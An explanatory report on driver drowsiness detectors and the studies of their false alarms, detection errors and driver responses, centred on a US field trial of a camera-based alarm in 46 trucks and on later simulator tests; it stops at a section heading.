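# Drowsiness detection for professional drivers: false alarms, supervisor responses and overreliance

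## How drowsiness detectors work and how their errors are counted

A drowsiness detector monitors a driver, or the way a vehicle moves, for signs that the driver is close to sleep, and gives an alert when it detects them. Trucking firms, bus operators and mines install these detectors because night shifts, long hours and monotonous roads make falling asleep at the wheel a common hazard. Van Schagen's review for the European Commission, *Road Safety Thematic Report* (2021), cites surveys in which more than half of long-haul drivers had at some time fallen asleep while driving. Fatigue plays a part in an estimated 15 to 20% of serious crashes, but individual studies range from 5% to 50%, partly because police can seldom establish afterwards that a driver was tired.

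Police have no roadside test for fatigue like the breath test for alcohol. Western countries instead limit professional drivers' hours, but Sprajcer, Thomas and colleagues (2021) point out in *How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?* that a worker can be tired on a roster that obeys every rule. A detector provides evidence of the driver's current state, which a logbook cannot. The value of that evidence depends on how often the alerts are right and how drivers, reviewers and managers respond to them.

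### Drowsiness, fatigue and microsleeps

*PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023), a review of research on eyelid measures, describes drowsiness as the transition between waking and sleep, when attention, mood and brain activity all change. Fatigue is broader. It includes the sleepiness that follows a short night or a shift worked against the body clock, but also the weariness that comes from long, overloaded or very dull work, which van Schagen calls task-related fatigue. A driver nine hours into a shift may be slow and bored but nowhere near sleep. The industry often uses the two words interchangeably, so the buyer of a "fatigue monitor" may get a device that detects little besides signs of sleep.

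A microsleep is an involuntary sleep lasting one or a few seconds. Researchers often identify it from the eyes alone. In a study of night-shift workers that Abe describes, any eye closure longer than half a second while driving counted as a microsleep. A truck at 90 km/h travels 50 metres during a two-second microsleep.

### What the sensors measure

The detectors that fleets have adopted in recent years mostly use a camera facing the driver, often with infrared light so that it works at night. Software finds the eyelids in each image and estimates how much of the eye they cover. The standard summary is PERCLOS, the percentage of time, over a set period, that the eyelids cover most of the pupil. *Estimation of Eye Closure Degree Using EEG Sensors* (2014), citing US government documents, gives the usual formula as the percentage of one minute that the eyelids are at least 80% closed, so six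 seconds of closure gives a PERCLOS of 10%. A system can also respond to one long closure, which is a different signal from a minute of drooping lids.

PERCLOS gained its reputation through laboratory research. In a 1998 experiment that Abe describes, Dinges and colleagues kept ten adults awake for 42 hours and measured how often they failed to respond promptly to a signal. PERCLOS tracked those lapses better than blinks or brain activity did. Researchers later tested a PERCLOS-triggered alarm in 46 US trucks.

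Results from driving studies are less consistent. On a closed track after 29 hours awake, PERCLOS rose in 16 drivers aged 21 to 33 but not in 17 drivers aged 50 to 65, even though the older group wandered more in the lane. This matters because professional drivers are retiring later, as *Unravelling the Complexity of Irregular Shiftwork, Fatigue and Sleep Health* (Mabry, Camden and colleagues, 2022) reports. In a simulator study, losing two to four hours of sleep left PERCLOS unchanged. Sunglasses, head movements and reflections can also hide the eyes completely.

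Two devices that both report PERCLOS may also measure different things. Abe found that studies differed in how far the eyelid had to close to count as closed (70%, 75% or 80%), which blinks they excluded (those shorter than 250, 400 or 500 milliseconds, or none), and how often they sampled the eyelid (from 2 to 120 times a second). When Jackson and colleagues kept 22 young adults up for a night, a camera system sampling three times a second showed no change, while an infrared device recorded more eye closure in the same people. Blinking also varies from one person to the next, which *Blinking Beyond EAR* (2025) lists among the main obstacles to detection.

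Headbands use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As sleep approaches, activity tends to strengthen in the theta band (about 4 to 8 cycles a second) and the alpha band (8 to 12). Sunglasses and darkness don't interfere with EEG, but good recordings take a lot of equipment. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) describes a study that used 26 gel electrodes in a simulator and 64 sponge electrodes on a real track. A headband has far fewer electrodes, and the driver must agree to wear it all shift. The strength of brain signals also varies considerably between people, so a threshold that suits one driver may be wrong for another.

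The oldest approach in ordinary cars infers drowsiness from steering or lane drift, without observing the driver. Van Schagen notes that car makers' own systems generally use steering. This approach is inexpensive and unobtrusive, but it can detect drowsiness only after driving has deteriorated, and bends, wind and road surface also affect a vehicle's movement. Even so, in simulator work that Abe reviews, a steering algorithm identified lane departures caused by drowsiness better than PERCLOS did. In another simulator study, a combination of brain and eye signals also outperformed PERCLOS. No single measure performs best across driving studies, so many researchers now combine several.

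### One alert, from eyelid to decision

Suppose a truck driver closes his eyes for two seconds on a night run. A camera records this, and software converts the images into a number, here the length of the closure. If the number is above a threshold, say one and a half seconds, the system gives a cab alert, which is a sound, a light or a vibrating seat.

Some systems base warnings on more than the driver's state. The European Commission's *In-vehicle detection and warning devices* describes the European Union's AWAKE project, which combined eyelid movement, grip and lane tracking with an estimate of traffic risk from digital maps and anti-collision sensors to decide whether and how to warn the driver.

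In many fleets, the system also sends a short video clip of the alert to a monitoring centre, a staffed office often run by the vendor. A reviewer judges from the clip whether the driver was drowsy or was, for example, squinting into headlights or glancing down at a gauge. An alert that the reviewer confirms is called a verified event. The centre then calls the company, and a supervisor decides whether to ring the driver, order a stop, send a relief driver or let the truck continue to the depot. One Australian freight fleet has operated both with and without the centre's calls. Triage means sorting alerts by whether they are real and how urgent they are, and choosing a response.

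Only the cab alert is fast enough to matter during the two seconds. Any later response affects only the rest of the night. Drivers often already know they are tired when the alert sounds. In a Dutch survey that van Schagen cites, 37% of truck drivers said they had started or continued a drive when they considered themselves too tired. Drivers who feel sleepy tend to open a window or turn up the music, which does little, and only rarely take a nap, which helps. Even an alert that works as designed changes almost nothing if the driver wakes for a minute and just opens a window.

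Researchers can test whether alerts have any effect by comparing a silent baseline, a period in which the system records events but warns nobody, with a later period in which the alerts are switched on.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm is an alert given when the driver was not drowsy, and a miss is a drowsy episode that produces no alert. The usual measures of a detector all compare the counts of these errors with the counts of correct alerts and correct silences. The table applies these measures to an invented fleet whose drivers have two drowsy episodes in 1,000 hours of driving. The fleet's detector has a sensitivity of 90% and gives one false alarm per 50 hours.

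| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | drowsy episodes ÷ driving hours | 2 per 1,000 hours |
| Sensitivity | detected episodes ÷ all drowsy episodes | 90% |
| False alarms per driving hour | false alarms ÷ driving hours | 0.02 |
| Precision | true alerts ÷ all alerts | about 8% |
| Specificity | wakeful minutes without an alarm ÷ all wakeful minutes | about 99.97% |

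On average the detector catches 1.8 of the two episodes and gives 20 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is about 8% (1.8 of 21.8). Yet a driver who works 50 hours a week would hear only one false alarm a week, and few people would consider the device bad for that.

Specificity can obscure how many false alarms a detector produces because it depends on the unit of time used for counting. If a detector gives 20 false alarms in 1,000 hours, or 60,000 minutes, its specificity is about 99.97% when counted by the minute. A vendor could report a higher figure for the same detector by counting in seconds. The number of false alarms per driving hour does not depend on this choice, and a fleet manager can use it to estimate how many clips or phone calls to expect.

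The arithmetic fits in one line, with the base rate expressed per hour:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false alarms per hour)

In a night fleet with 20 drowsy episodes per 1,000 hours, the same detector would give 18 true alerts and 20 false ones, a precision of 47%. Precision in one fleet is therefore a poor guide to precision in another with different shifts. To reach 50% in the original fleet, the engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one per 556 hours.

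Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) explain in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that, because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly give false alarms. Drowsy driving is more common than collisions, especially at night, but the same reasoning applies.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The next table shows the same invented fleet over the same 1,000 hours at three threshold levels. The middle row repeats the example above, and the figures in the other rows are also invented.

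| Threshold | Sensitivity | True alerts | False alarms | Missed episodes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (alerts early) | 95% | 1.9 | 100 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Middle | 90% | 1.8 | 20 | 0.2 | 8% |
| High (alerts late) | 60% | 1.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 23% |

Over 10,000 hours, moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches one more drowsy episode and adds 800 false alarms. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one removes 160 false alarms and misses six more episodes. False alarms change how people respond to true ones. If they caused only a moment's annoyance, the low threshold would be the obvious choice, since a miss can kill. Jones describes the same tradeoff for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. Alerting earlier gives the driver more time to react but also produces more unnecessary alerts, which reduce trust.

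### Nobody has a perfect reference for "drowsy"

All these figures depend on knowing when the driver was actually drowsy. Researchers estimate this, usually from the driver's own rating, an observer's rating, eye closure or brain activity, and count the detector's errors against that estimate.

The most common self-rating scale is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), which runs from 1, extremely alert, to 9, very sleepy and fighting sleep. At 7 the driver is sleepy but needs no effort to stay awake, and at 8 staying awake takes some effort. Each rating is quick, but an experimenter has to keep asking for them, and they don't cover the minutes in between. *On-Road Detection of Driver Fatigue and Drowsiness during Medium-Distance Journeys* reports that drivers often don't know precisely how sleepy they are. *UL-DD* (2025), a drowsiness dataset whose participants rated themselves every four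 minutes, reports a consistency score of 0.99 out of 1. This doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because a driver who always underrated his sleepiness would also be consistent.

*Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness* (Uchiyama, Sawai and colleagues, 2023) compared several measures of drowsiness in the same drivers. Participants drove a monotonous night expressway in a simulator for eight sessions, rating their own drowsiness aloud while instruments recorded their eyes, brain activity and lane position. Three trained raters then scored the face videos in five-second segments without seeing the other data. All the measures were correlated with each other, but some only weakly. Converted back to ordinary correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, the averages were about 0.79 between the raters and PERCLOS, 0.50 between self-rating and PERCLOS, and 0.24 between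 self-rating and theta activity. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because all 17 people in the analysis were in their twenties and the researchers kept only those whose self-ratings had ranged widely between alert and very sleepy.

In an earlier study, *Observer Rated Sleepiness and Real Road Driving*, Anund, Fors and colleagues (2013) had observers in the back seat rate the sleepiness of 24 drivers on a motorway. The setting was more realistic, but Uchiyama and colleagues object that the observer could hear the drivers report their own sleepiness scores, which may have influenced the ratings.

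A detector's measured accuracy depends on which stand-in for drowsiness it is tested against. A camera system will tend to agree better with people watching video of the driver, because both judge by the eyes, than with the driver's own account. Regulators have not settled on one stand-in. According to *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025), the European Union recognises the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) as its criterion, while some Chinese standards use blinks and yawns.

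Reviewers at a fleet's monitoring centre see clips of alerts, so they can estimate precision, at least in the sense of how often a person agreed with the software. They do not watch the hours in which nothing triggered, so misses go uncounted. A fleet therefore cannot calculate sensitivity from its own records unless someone also reviews a sample of the driving that triggered no alert.

Drivers and engineers may disagree about which alarms are false. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, separate false alarms, which correspond to no threat and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which occur in situations that the algorithm rates as hazardous but the driver does not. A beep caused by a reflection on spectacles is a false alarm. A beep after a long, heavy blink seems unnecessary to a driver who feels fine, though the driver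 may be wrong.

### What people do with alarms

The "cry wolf" effect, named by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz in *Cry Wolf* (1984), is the loss of belief in warnings that follows false alarms. The book examines, among other topics, how the pacing of warnings affects this loss and whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restores credibility. Alarm fatigue is a related term for slower, weaker or absent responses from people who receive too many alerts, especially false ones. Even a well-rested supervisor can have it.

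In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people's use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, in which people trust a system more than its accuracy justifies and so fail to monitor it. Disuse is neglect of the system, commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers set the threshold without considering the base rate of the condition being detected. The example of the invented fleet shows how easily false alarms arise this way.

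Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system: compliance, which is acting when an alert comes, and reliance, which is relaxing when there is no alert. In Meyer's example of a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, a pilot complies by acting when the light comes on and relies on it by never thinking about ice while it is off. False alarms should mainly damage compliance and misses should mainly damage reliance, although experiments disagree on how separate these effects are.

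Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured how people respond to alarms as precision falls. Students did mental arithmetic while running a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm flagged faulty containers. In every condition, the alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers and falsely flagged 40% of the good ones. Only the base rate of faults changed, which moved precision from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check whether an alarm was correct, those at 70% and 90% precision answered nearly every alarm, while those at 10% ended up answering about 16%. Of the 35 people who worked at a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms.

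Ignoring the alarms made sense in the experiment, because students lost as many points for a missed fault as for a needless repair. On the road, missing real drowsiness is far worse than stopping needlessly. But a driver who has heard twenty false beeps has little reason, from experience, to pull over at the next one, and the invented fleet's precision of 8% is lower than the worst the students faced.

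The result changed when a second group of 80 students could open a display that showed for certain whether an alarm was true, which took about eight seconds. Even at 10% precision, they checked almost every alarm and ignored hardly any. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, but adding another task did affect their behaviour. At the lower levels of precision, participants who could check alarms completed about a fifth less arithmetic than those who could not.

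The students in the experiments made 100 decisions in 13 minutes, which is different from the work of a dispatcher who gets two alerts a night. Still, the experiments are the best argument for having somebody review the video. A reviewer at a monitoring centre can check an alert, but a supervisor who gets a phone call and no clip cannot, and has other work to do.

### Overreliance by drivers, supervisors and companies

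A driver relies too much on a detector by driving on while sleepy because no alert has sounded yet, or by treating the alert as a way to stay awake. Researchers have worried about this for decades, but the evidence is thin. Van Schagen found no empirical support for it as of 2021. The European Commission's older web page describes the risk as confirmed, citing a study by Vincent, Noy and Laing. But it reports that drivers with the warning system took no more breaks than the others, were no less tired, and generally ignored the signals. These results fit poor compliance better than overreliance, since drivers who ignore a device are hardly relying on it.

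A supervisor relies too much on a detector when they treat the absence of alarms as proof that a driver is fit. In the invented fleet, silence is correct in nearly every minute because drowsy episodes are rare, so experience will keep confirming this belief. But even a disconnected detector would be silent for all 60,000 minutes and wrong in only two of them. A long run of shifts without alarms is therefore weak evidence that the device works, and weaker evidence that a particular driver slept well. Manzey and colleagues found that when silence was correct at least 86% of the time and participants could not check it, all of them trusted it.

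Companies can also rely too much on detectors when they make decisions about rosters and budgets. Managers may treat buying cameras as their fatigue programme and leave the night schedule unchanged. They may also take a fall in alerts as a sign that drivers are better rested when the vendor has raised the alert threshold. Sprajcer and colleagues advise employers to check the sensitivity and specificity of any detector they choose, because performance varies between products. Mabry and colleagues describe detection as a supplement to education and safety management, and call for more work on the causes of fatigue, including industry practices.

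## The US field trial of a drowsiness alarm in 46 trucks

Researchers fitted 46 US trucks with a prototype alarm called the Driver Fatigue Monitor, a dashboard camera from Attention Technologies. Three US government agencies, responsible for road safety, trucking and highways, sponsored the trial, and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute began collecting data in 2002. *The Drowsy Driver Warning System Field Operational Test* (Hanowski, Blanco and colleagues, 2008) describes how the team gathered the data. *Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers* (Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues, 2009) analyses the results.

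Although the hardware is long out of date, the trial still matters because the researchers checked more than 15,000 alerts against video and compared drivers who heard the alarm with drivers who did not.

### How the trial ran

The data cover 102 drivers from three freight companies, who drove about 2.4 million miles. Some made out-and-back runs and others stayed on the road for about a week at a time. Four cameras in each truck filmed the driver's face, the road ahead and both sides of the vehicle, and the drivers wore wrist monitors that estimated sleep from movement. The drivers all first took a course on fatigue that lasted about two hours.

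The test group had 78 drivers and the control group had 24. In the control group, the device recorded when it would have given an alert but never gave one. The test group was to have two silent weeks followed by nine weeks with alerts. Breakdowns and delivery schedules lengthened the silent baseline to an average of 39 days, and the period with alerts averaged 63 days. The analysts also split each control driver's record at day 39 to provide a comparison for the silent baseline. They excluded six drivers whose equipment problems had disrupted the schedule, leaving 73 in the test group and 23 in the control group.

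According to Hanowski and colleagues, the team assigned drivers to the groups at random, but the groups still differed. In the first 39 days, before anyone had heard an alert, control drivers had 4.3 crashes, near-crashes and lesser conflicts per 100 hours, against 2.4 for test drivers. Comparing the change in the test group with the change in the control group over the same period therefore gives better evidence than simply comparing the two groups.

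### The alarm's rule

The device calculated PERCLOS over a moving window and gave two levels of alert. The first was a single tone. The second, the full alert, sounded once a second with a visual warning until the driver pressed a button. The display then showed the length of the longest eye closure and how many warnings the driver had received. Drivers could choose among three settings.

| Setting | Window | First alert | Full alert |
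|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 minutes | 10% (30 seconds of closure) | 12% (36 seconds) |
| Medium | 3 minutes | 9% (16.2 seconds) | 12% (21.6 seconds) |
| High | 1 minute | 8% (4.8 seconds) | 12% (7.2 seconds) |

With this rule the device could detect eyelids drooping over several minutes, but not a single microsleep. A two-second closure adds only about one percentage point to a three-minute PERCLOS, or about three at the high setting, so a driver who had been alert until nodding off once would have heard no alarm.

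The device started on medium sensitivity when the researchers switched the alerts on, and most drivers left it there. Most of those who changed it chose low, which gave fewer alerts.

The device worked only when the truck was moving at 35 mph (56 km/h) or more and the light in the cab was at or below 50 lux, roughly that of a dim room. The camera could not follow eyes behind glasses, so the researchers recruited drivers who did not wear them. They tried the device on one driver who did, and it could not find his eyes reliably. The drivers in the analysis spent 39,223 hours at the wheel, but the device could give alerts in only 13,936 of those hours, a little over a third.

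### Nineteen alerts in twenty were false

The researchers narrowed the data to the conditions that suited the device best, which were at least 30 minutes of continuous driving at 35 mph or more, in near darkness. The device registered 74,638 alerts in these periods, including those it recorded silently. Reviewers watched the video for a sample of 15,386 and counted an alert as valid if slow eye closure had caused it. They found 721 valid alerts, a precision of 4.7%.

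The share of valid alerts varied widely between drivers. For the median driver, only 1.3% were valid. Of the 90 drivers who had any alerts, 31 had no valid ones, while for one driver 42% were valid.

Many of the false alerts occurred because the software counted the driver's eyes as closed whenever the camera could not find them. Turning to check a mirror or looking down at a logbook therefore raised a driver's PERCLOS. On the medium setting, nine two-second looks at the mirrors within three minutes were enough to set off the first tone. Changing lanes in heavy traffic, when a careful driver checks the mirrors repeatedly, could trigger a false alert. So could a camera that someone had knocked out of line while moving things around the cab.

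The researchers also compared the device's PERCLOS with figures that other reviewers had calculated by hand from video, frame by frame, for 294 moments of driving. The correlation was 0.09, or almost none. The two figures differed by 7.1 percentage points on average, which is large given that the first alert on the medium setting came at 9%.

Drivers in the test group silenced 41,298 full alerts in the 7,289 hours the device was live for them, or between five and six an hour. The invented fleet in the previous section had one false alarm in 50 hours. The alerts came in bunches, though. The researchers examined the hour before each of 221 dangerous events. The device recorded 300 alerts in those hours, all of them before 38 of the events. Some drivers must have gone for hours without an alert while others heard the alarm every few minutes.

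The 4.7% precision may be too low, because reviewers may have rejected some valid alerts. In a quality check, a more experienced reviewer agreed with 98% of their rejections but only 52% of their acceptances, so inspectors rechecked every accepted alert but not every rejected one. If 2% of the rejected alerts were valid, the sample held about 300 more valid alerts and the precision was nearer 6.6%. Also, "valid" meant only that the driver's eyes had closed slowly. The reviewers did not compare the alerts with any independent measure of sleepiness, such as brain activity or the driver's own rating.

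The trial's quality check is relevant to today's monitoring centres. Trained people reviewed the alerts on video, with no phone to answer and nobody waiting for a decision, yet about half of the alerts they accepted should have been rejected.

### What the alarm missed

Blanco and colleagues did not examine driving in which no alert occurred, so they draw no conclusion about the device's sensitivity, but their event counts give a partial view of it. While the alerts were switched on and the device was able to work, test drivers had 117 safety-critical events, meaning crashes, near-crashes or lesser conflicts that called for avoiding action. Analysts who watched the video judged that the driver had seemed drowsy or less than alert before 41 of them. The device had given an alert in the preceding hour in only 22 of the 117. Even if all 22 were among the 41, at least 19 events in which the driver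 had seemed drowsy or less than alert had no alert in the preceding hour.

This is a small number, and the analysts knew that an event was about to follow when they judged the driver's face. It still shows that the prototype missed some drowsiness despite giving thousands of false alerts. The prototype made many errors of both kinds, false alerts and misses, because its measurement was poor, and changing the threshold would not have fixed that.

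### Drowsiness, dangerous events and sleep

The table gives the main outcomes for each group before and after the test group began to hear alerts. The control group never heard any.

| Outcome | Control, first 39 days | Control, afterwards | Test, silent | Test, with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours driven | 4,035 | 4,605 | 10,292 | 20,291 |
| Safety-critical events per 100 hours | 4.29 | 3.15 | 2.43 | 2.74 |
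| Events with a drowsy driver per 100 hours | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Sleep per 24 hours | 5.47 hours | 5.74 hours | 5.49 hours | 5.67 hours |
| Time from a valid alert to the next stop | 64 minutes | 68 minutes | 59 minutes | 66 minutes |

Blanco and colleagues conclude that drivers in the test group were less drowsy. The evidence for this is the device's own readings. With the alerts on, the test group's PERCLOS was 1.44 points lower than in its silent weeks, a statistically significant fall. It was also about 1.5 points lower than the control group's, but that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers also worked out PERCLOS by hand for 1,433 moments picked at random from the whole trial. Their figures averaged about 6% in every condition and did not change significantly when the alerts came on.

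The manual figures include daytime driving, when the device was on standby, so they could have missed an improvement that occurred only at night. But the device's reading barely tracked eye closure, so its fall of a point and a half is weak evidence that drivers were more awake. The reading could also have fallen because drivers learned that looking away set off a noise and so looked away less. Blanco and colleagues raise this possibility when discussing another result, and note that it would be good if drivers were cutting out distractions but bad if they were checking their mirrors less. Nobody analysed where the drivers looked, so the trial cannot settle the question.

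The rate of safety-critical events rose slightly among test drivers after the alerts came on, while it dropped among control drivers. The researchers found 1,124 such events in all: 28 crashes, counting any contact with an object, 112 near-crashes and 984 lesser conflicts. Neither group nor period had a significant effect alone, and the interaction between them was borderline, in the direction unfavorable to the device. The results were similar when the researchers counted only events in which the truck driver was at fault, or only those that occurred when the device could work.

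The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, such as preventing one drowsy event in five. Only 221 of the 1,124 events, and five of the 28 crashes, happened in conditions where the device could have given a warning. Reviewers saw signs of drowsiness in 77 of the 221, and these were spread over both groups and all periods.

The alerts did not lead drivers to sleep more. The test group's average sleep rose by about ten minutes a day, but the control group's rose by more, and neither change was significant. Of the five measures of sleep, only the longest unbroken stretch showed an effect. It was about ten minutes longer with alerts, which may well be chance, given that five measures were tested. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made drivers take the alerts less seriously, which would explain why the alerts did little to change their sleep.

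### The alerts did not become rarer

Valid alerts did not decline over the weeks, although they should have if the alarm had taught drivers to rest. The statistical model estimated slightly more than one valid alert a week for the test group with the alarm on. This rate was no lower than in the weeks when the alarm was silent, and it was significantly higher than the control group's.

Blanco and colleagues consider whether drivers pushed their limits because they knew the system would tell them when to rest. That would be overreliance, but the test drivers' extra valid alerts are weak evidence for it. Test drivers already tended to have more valid alerts than control drivers before they had heard one, although that gap was not significant. The device also switched from low to medium sensitivity when the alerts came on, and the medium setting triggers at a lower PERCLOS over a shorter window,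 so some increase would be likely even if the drivers were no sleepier. The difference amounts to a fraction of an alert a week, which Blanco and colleagues call practically negligible.

A change in the alarm threshold is easy to miss when comparing a silent baseline with a live period, so a fleet manager reading a vendor's before-and-after chart should ask whether both periods used the same threshold.

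### What drivers did after an alert

Reviewers watched the five minutes of video that followed each of the 721 valid alerts, including those the device had recorded silently. The most common behaviour was looking away from the road ahead, followed by shifting in the seat, reaching or stretching, and then touching the face. Sleepy people do these things anyway. The mix of behaviours was the same whether or not the driver had heard the alert.

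The alarm did not get drivers to take breaks sooner either. After a valid alert, test drivers kept driving for an average of 59 minutes before stopping for ten minutes or more in the silent weeks, and 66 minutes when they could hear the alert. This increase just missed statistical significance.

The survey results were consistent with the video. Staff of the Volpe Center, a government transport research institute, analysed questionnaires from 48 of the drivers, 33 of them in the test group, and drew on discussions with 14 test drivers. The researchers wanted drivers to stop after an alert, but drivers often reported talking on the phone or rolling down a window instead. Blanco and colleagues note that a driver may have nowhere safe to pull over, and that drivers who can't do what an alarm requires will probably get frustrated and stop using it.

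Drivers had to press the button to stop a full alert, so the number of presses doesn't show whether they took it seriously. The time they took to press it is more informative, averaging 17 seconds between 8 and 9 p.m. and 52 seconds between 3 and 4 a.m. Part of the reason may be that drowsy people react slowly. But the reviewers also noticed drivers turning the alarm's volume right down, and sometimes turning up the radio, so that they could leave it sounding. One driver in heavy rain let it run until he was through the worst of it, apparently because he was concentrating on the road. Four others let it sound so often, to avoid pressing the button repeatedly, that the device could not go into standby properly, and the analysts had to exclude them from this part of the study.

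Slow responses in the small hours are therefore hard to interpret, because response times alone don't show whether the drivers were those who most needed the alarm or those who had most thoroughly given up on it.

### Why drivers kept it on but would not recommend it

Most of the drivers surveyed said they had seldom ignored the device and that false alarms had not stopped them from relying on it. Yet they hesitated to recommend it or to keep using it. They had been optimistic before the trial that it would make them safer, but their opinions afterwards were mostly neutral.

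These answers can be reconciled. Drivers could turn the alerts down but not off, because only the researchers had the key. The trial also paid them between $1,050 and $1,500 for taking part, so putting up with a flawed device for nine weeks was a small burden. They said they were most likely to use its feedback when they felt very tired, which is when an alert is most likely to be right. Recommending the device, however, means vouching for how well it works on an ordinary night. In the survey, drivers were also more positive about what the device could become than about how it performed.

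The researchers had explained in training that the device was unreliable in daylight and at dawn and dusk, but many drivers still found it hard to disregard the false alerts when judging it. The researchers also compared drivers with strongly favourable and unfavourable opinions, 14 people in all. Those who disliked the device tended to have had a smaller share of valid alerts. This is consistent with opinions following accuracy, though the sample is tiny. Every driver in the most enthusiastic group did long-haul work.

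The drivers' self-reports probably make the device look better than it was. A driver who says he seldom ignored it may count pressing the button as paying attention, and video showed that some drivers had found ways to avoid hearing it.

### What fleet managers expected

The research team also telephoned managers at trucking companies, who had not used the device and were responding to a description of it. Most saw it as a way to prevent accidents and save money, although several thought their own company did not need it. Lower insurance rates or tax credits would have made them more likely to buy it. They worried about false alerts, reliability and upkeep.

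They also expected drivers to see the device as a way for management to watch them and find reasons to punish or dismiss them. They thought drivers would accept it if the company explained clearly how it would use the data and did not use it to punish them. Blanco and colleagues add that drivers may refuse to use such a device if they think its purpose is to shift the blame onto them after a crash. In this trial the alarm sounded only in the cab. A company that also receives the alerts, as one did in the Australian freight fleet, has to decide how it will use them and whether they can lead to punishment.

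### What has changed since

Some of the prototype's faults could be fixed technically. Blanco and colleagues recommended a better camera position and stricter rules about what counts as a closed eye. *PERCLOS+* (Hanowski, Bowman and colleagues, 2008) describes a successor that the same institute had already built. The successor combined PERCLOS with a measure of lane drift, and in preliminary road tests it was more robust than a system that relied on one measure. Many current fleet cameras also track head and gaze direction, so their software can tell a mirror check from a closed eye. They generally work in daylight and through ordinary glasses. This trial is therefore not a good reason to expect 19 out of 20 alerts from such a camera to be false.

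Researchers have not yet settled on a threshold for drowsiness. *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* (2026), from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, continues the search for valid and reliable standards, using data from 61 drivers on real roads. The drivers were normally rested, and the researchers used undemanding driving to make them drowsy, so that the change from alert to drowsy would resemble an ordinary driver's. The truck trial's cut-offs of 8, 9 or 10% were reasonable at the time, but none has become a standard boundary between safe and unsafe driving.

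Other findings depend little on the camera. A driver with a delivery to make and no lay-by in sight will find it hard to stop even when the alert is accurate, and opening a window is still easier than sleeping. Managers still have to persuade drivers that an alert will not be used against them. Crashes are also so rare that the researchers recorded only five in 2.4 million miles of driving in the conditions where the alarm could have helped, even though they counted any contact with an object as a crash.

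The lack of any change in stopping is harder to interpret. The analysts looked only at valid alerts, which seems to rule out faulty hardware as the explanation, but the drivers had heard those alerts among a great many false ones and had no reason to treat them differently. The trial therefore shows how drivers responded to an alarm they had learned to doubt. Track and simulator experiments can test more directly whether a warned driver stops, because they can give people a warning without weeks of false alarms beforehand.

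## Track and simulator tests of whether warned drivers stop

A sleepy driver who hears an alarm can pull over and sleep, or shake off the drowsiness for a few minutes and drive on. An alarm that only helps drivers carry on may still prevent some crashes, but it leaves them as short of sleep as before. Several research teams have studied how drivers respond by putting tired people on a test track or in a simulator and recording what they did. Because these drivers were sleepy, most of the warnings should have been right.

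### Warned drivers took no more breaks

Vincent, Noy and Laing had 32 drivers make two long overnight drives on a closed track, a week apart. Half of them had a working fatigue warning system on the second night. Everyone could stop whenever and for as long as they wanted. The warned drivers took no more breaks than the others, and they drove and stayed parked for as long. They were also no less tired, by their own ratings or by objective measures.

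The design was good because each driver's first night showed how they drove and rested without warnings. But only 16 drivers had the system, for one night each, so the study could have detected only a large change.

The breaks lasted 30 minutes on average, and the European Commission reports that they reduced fatigue only slightly and briefly. It adds that well-rested drivers may benefit from breaks on a daytime trip, but that breaks help less when people are driving through the night and losing sleep. The number of stops is therefore an imperfect measure of an alarm's value, since a driver can obey the alarm, park for half an hour and set off again nearly as sleepy.

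*In-vehicle Drowsy Driving Detection and Alerting* (Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test, run for the US road safety agency. The researchers had 72 men aged 21 to 30 stay awake from 8 a.m. and put them in a moving simulator from 2 to 6 the next morning. The route was 220 miles of quiet motorway with rest areas, where drivers could nap, walk about or drink coffee. A third of the men had no alerts, a third had a lane departure warning, and a third had that warning plus a drowsiness alert. The drowsiness alert included an attention scale on the dashboard. When the scale reached its lowest level, the system added a coffee cup icon, a suggestion to take a break and a sound that continued until the driver pressed a button.

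The researchers also tried to reproduce the temptation to keep driving. They told the men that they would lose $85 if they left the road or crashed, and would earn $1 for every minute under four hours, up to $50. Everyone received the same payment in the end. The drive took about three and a half hours without stopping, so a half-hour nap would have cost a driver who kept to the speed limit his whole bonus.

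| Average for each group | No alerts | Lane warning only | Lane warning and drowsiness alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departures per minute | 0.266 | 0.115 | 0.104 |
| PERCLOS in the minute before a lane departure | 14% | 19% | 8% |
| Breaks per driver | 1.13 | 1.38 | 1.21 |
| Self-rated sleepiness at the start of a break (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The number, length and timing of breaks did not differ significantly between the groups. Four of the 24 men with the drowsiness alert said it had changed their behaviour, and only two of those said it had prompted them to stop.

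Drivers took so few breaks that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The averages and spreads that Gaspar and colleagues report are compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer breaks per hour to a third more. They rule out the result a fleet manager might hope for, in which most drivers respond to the alert by pulling over.

### Warnings did improve driving

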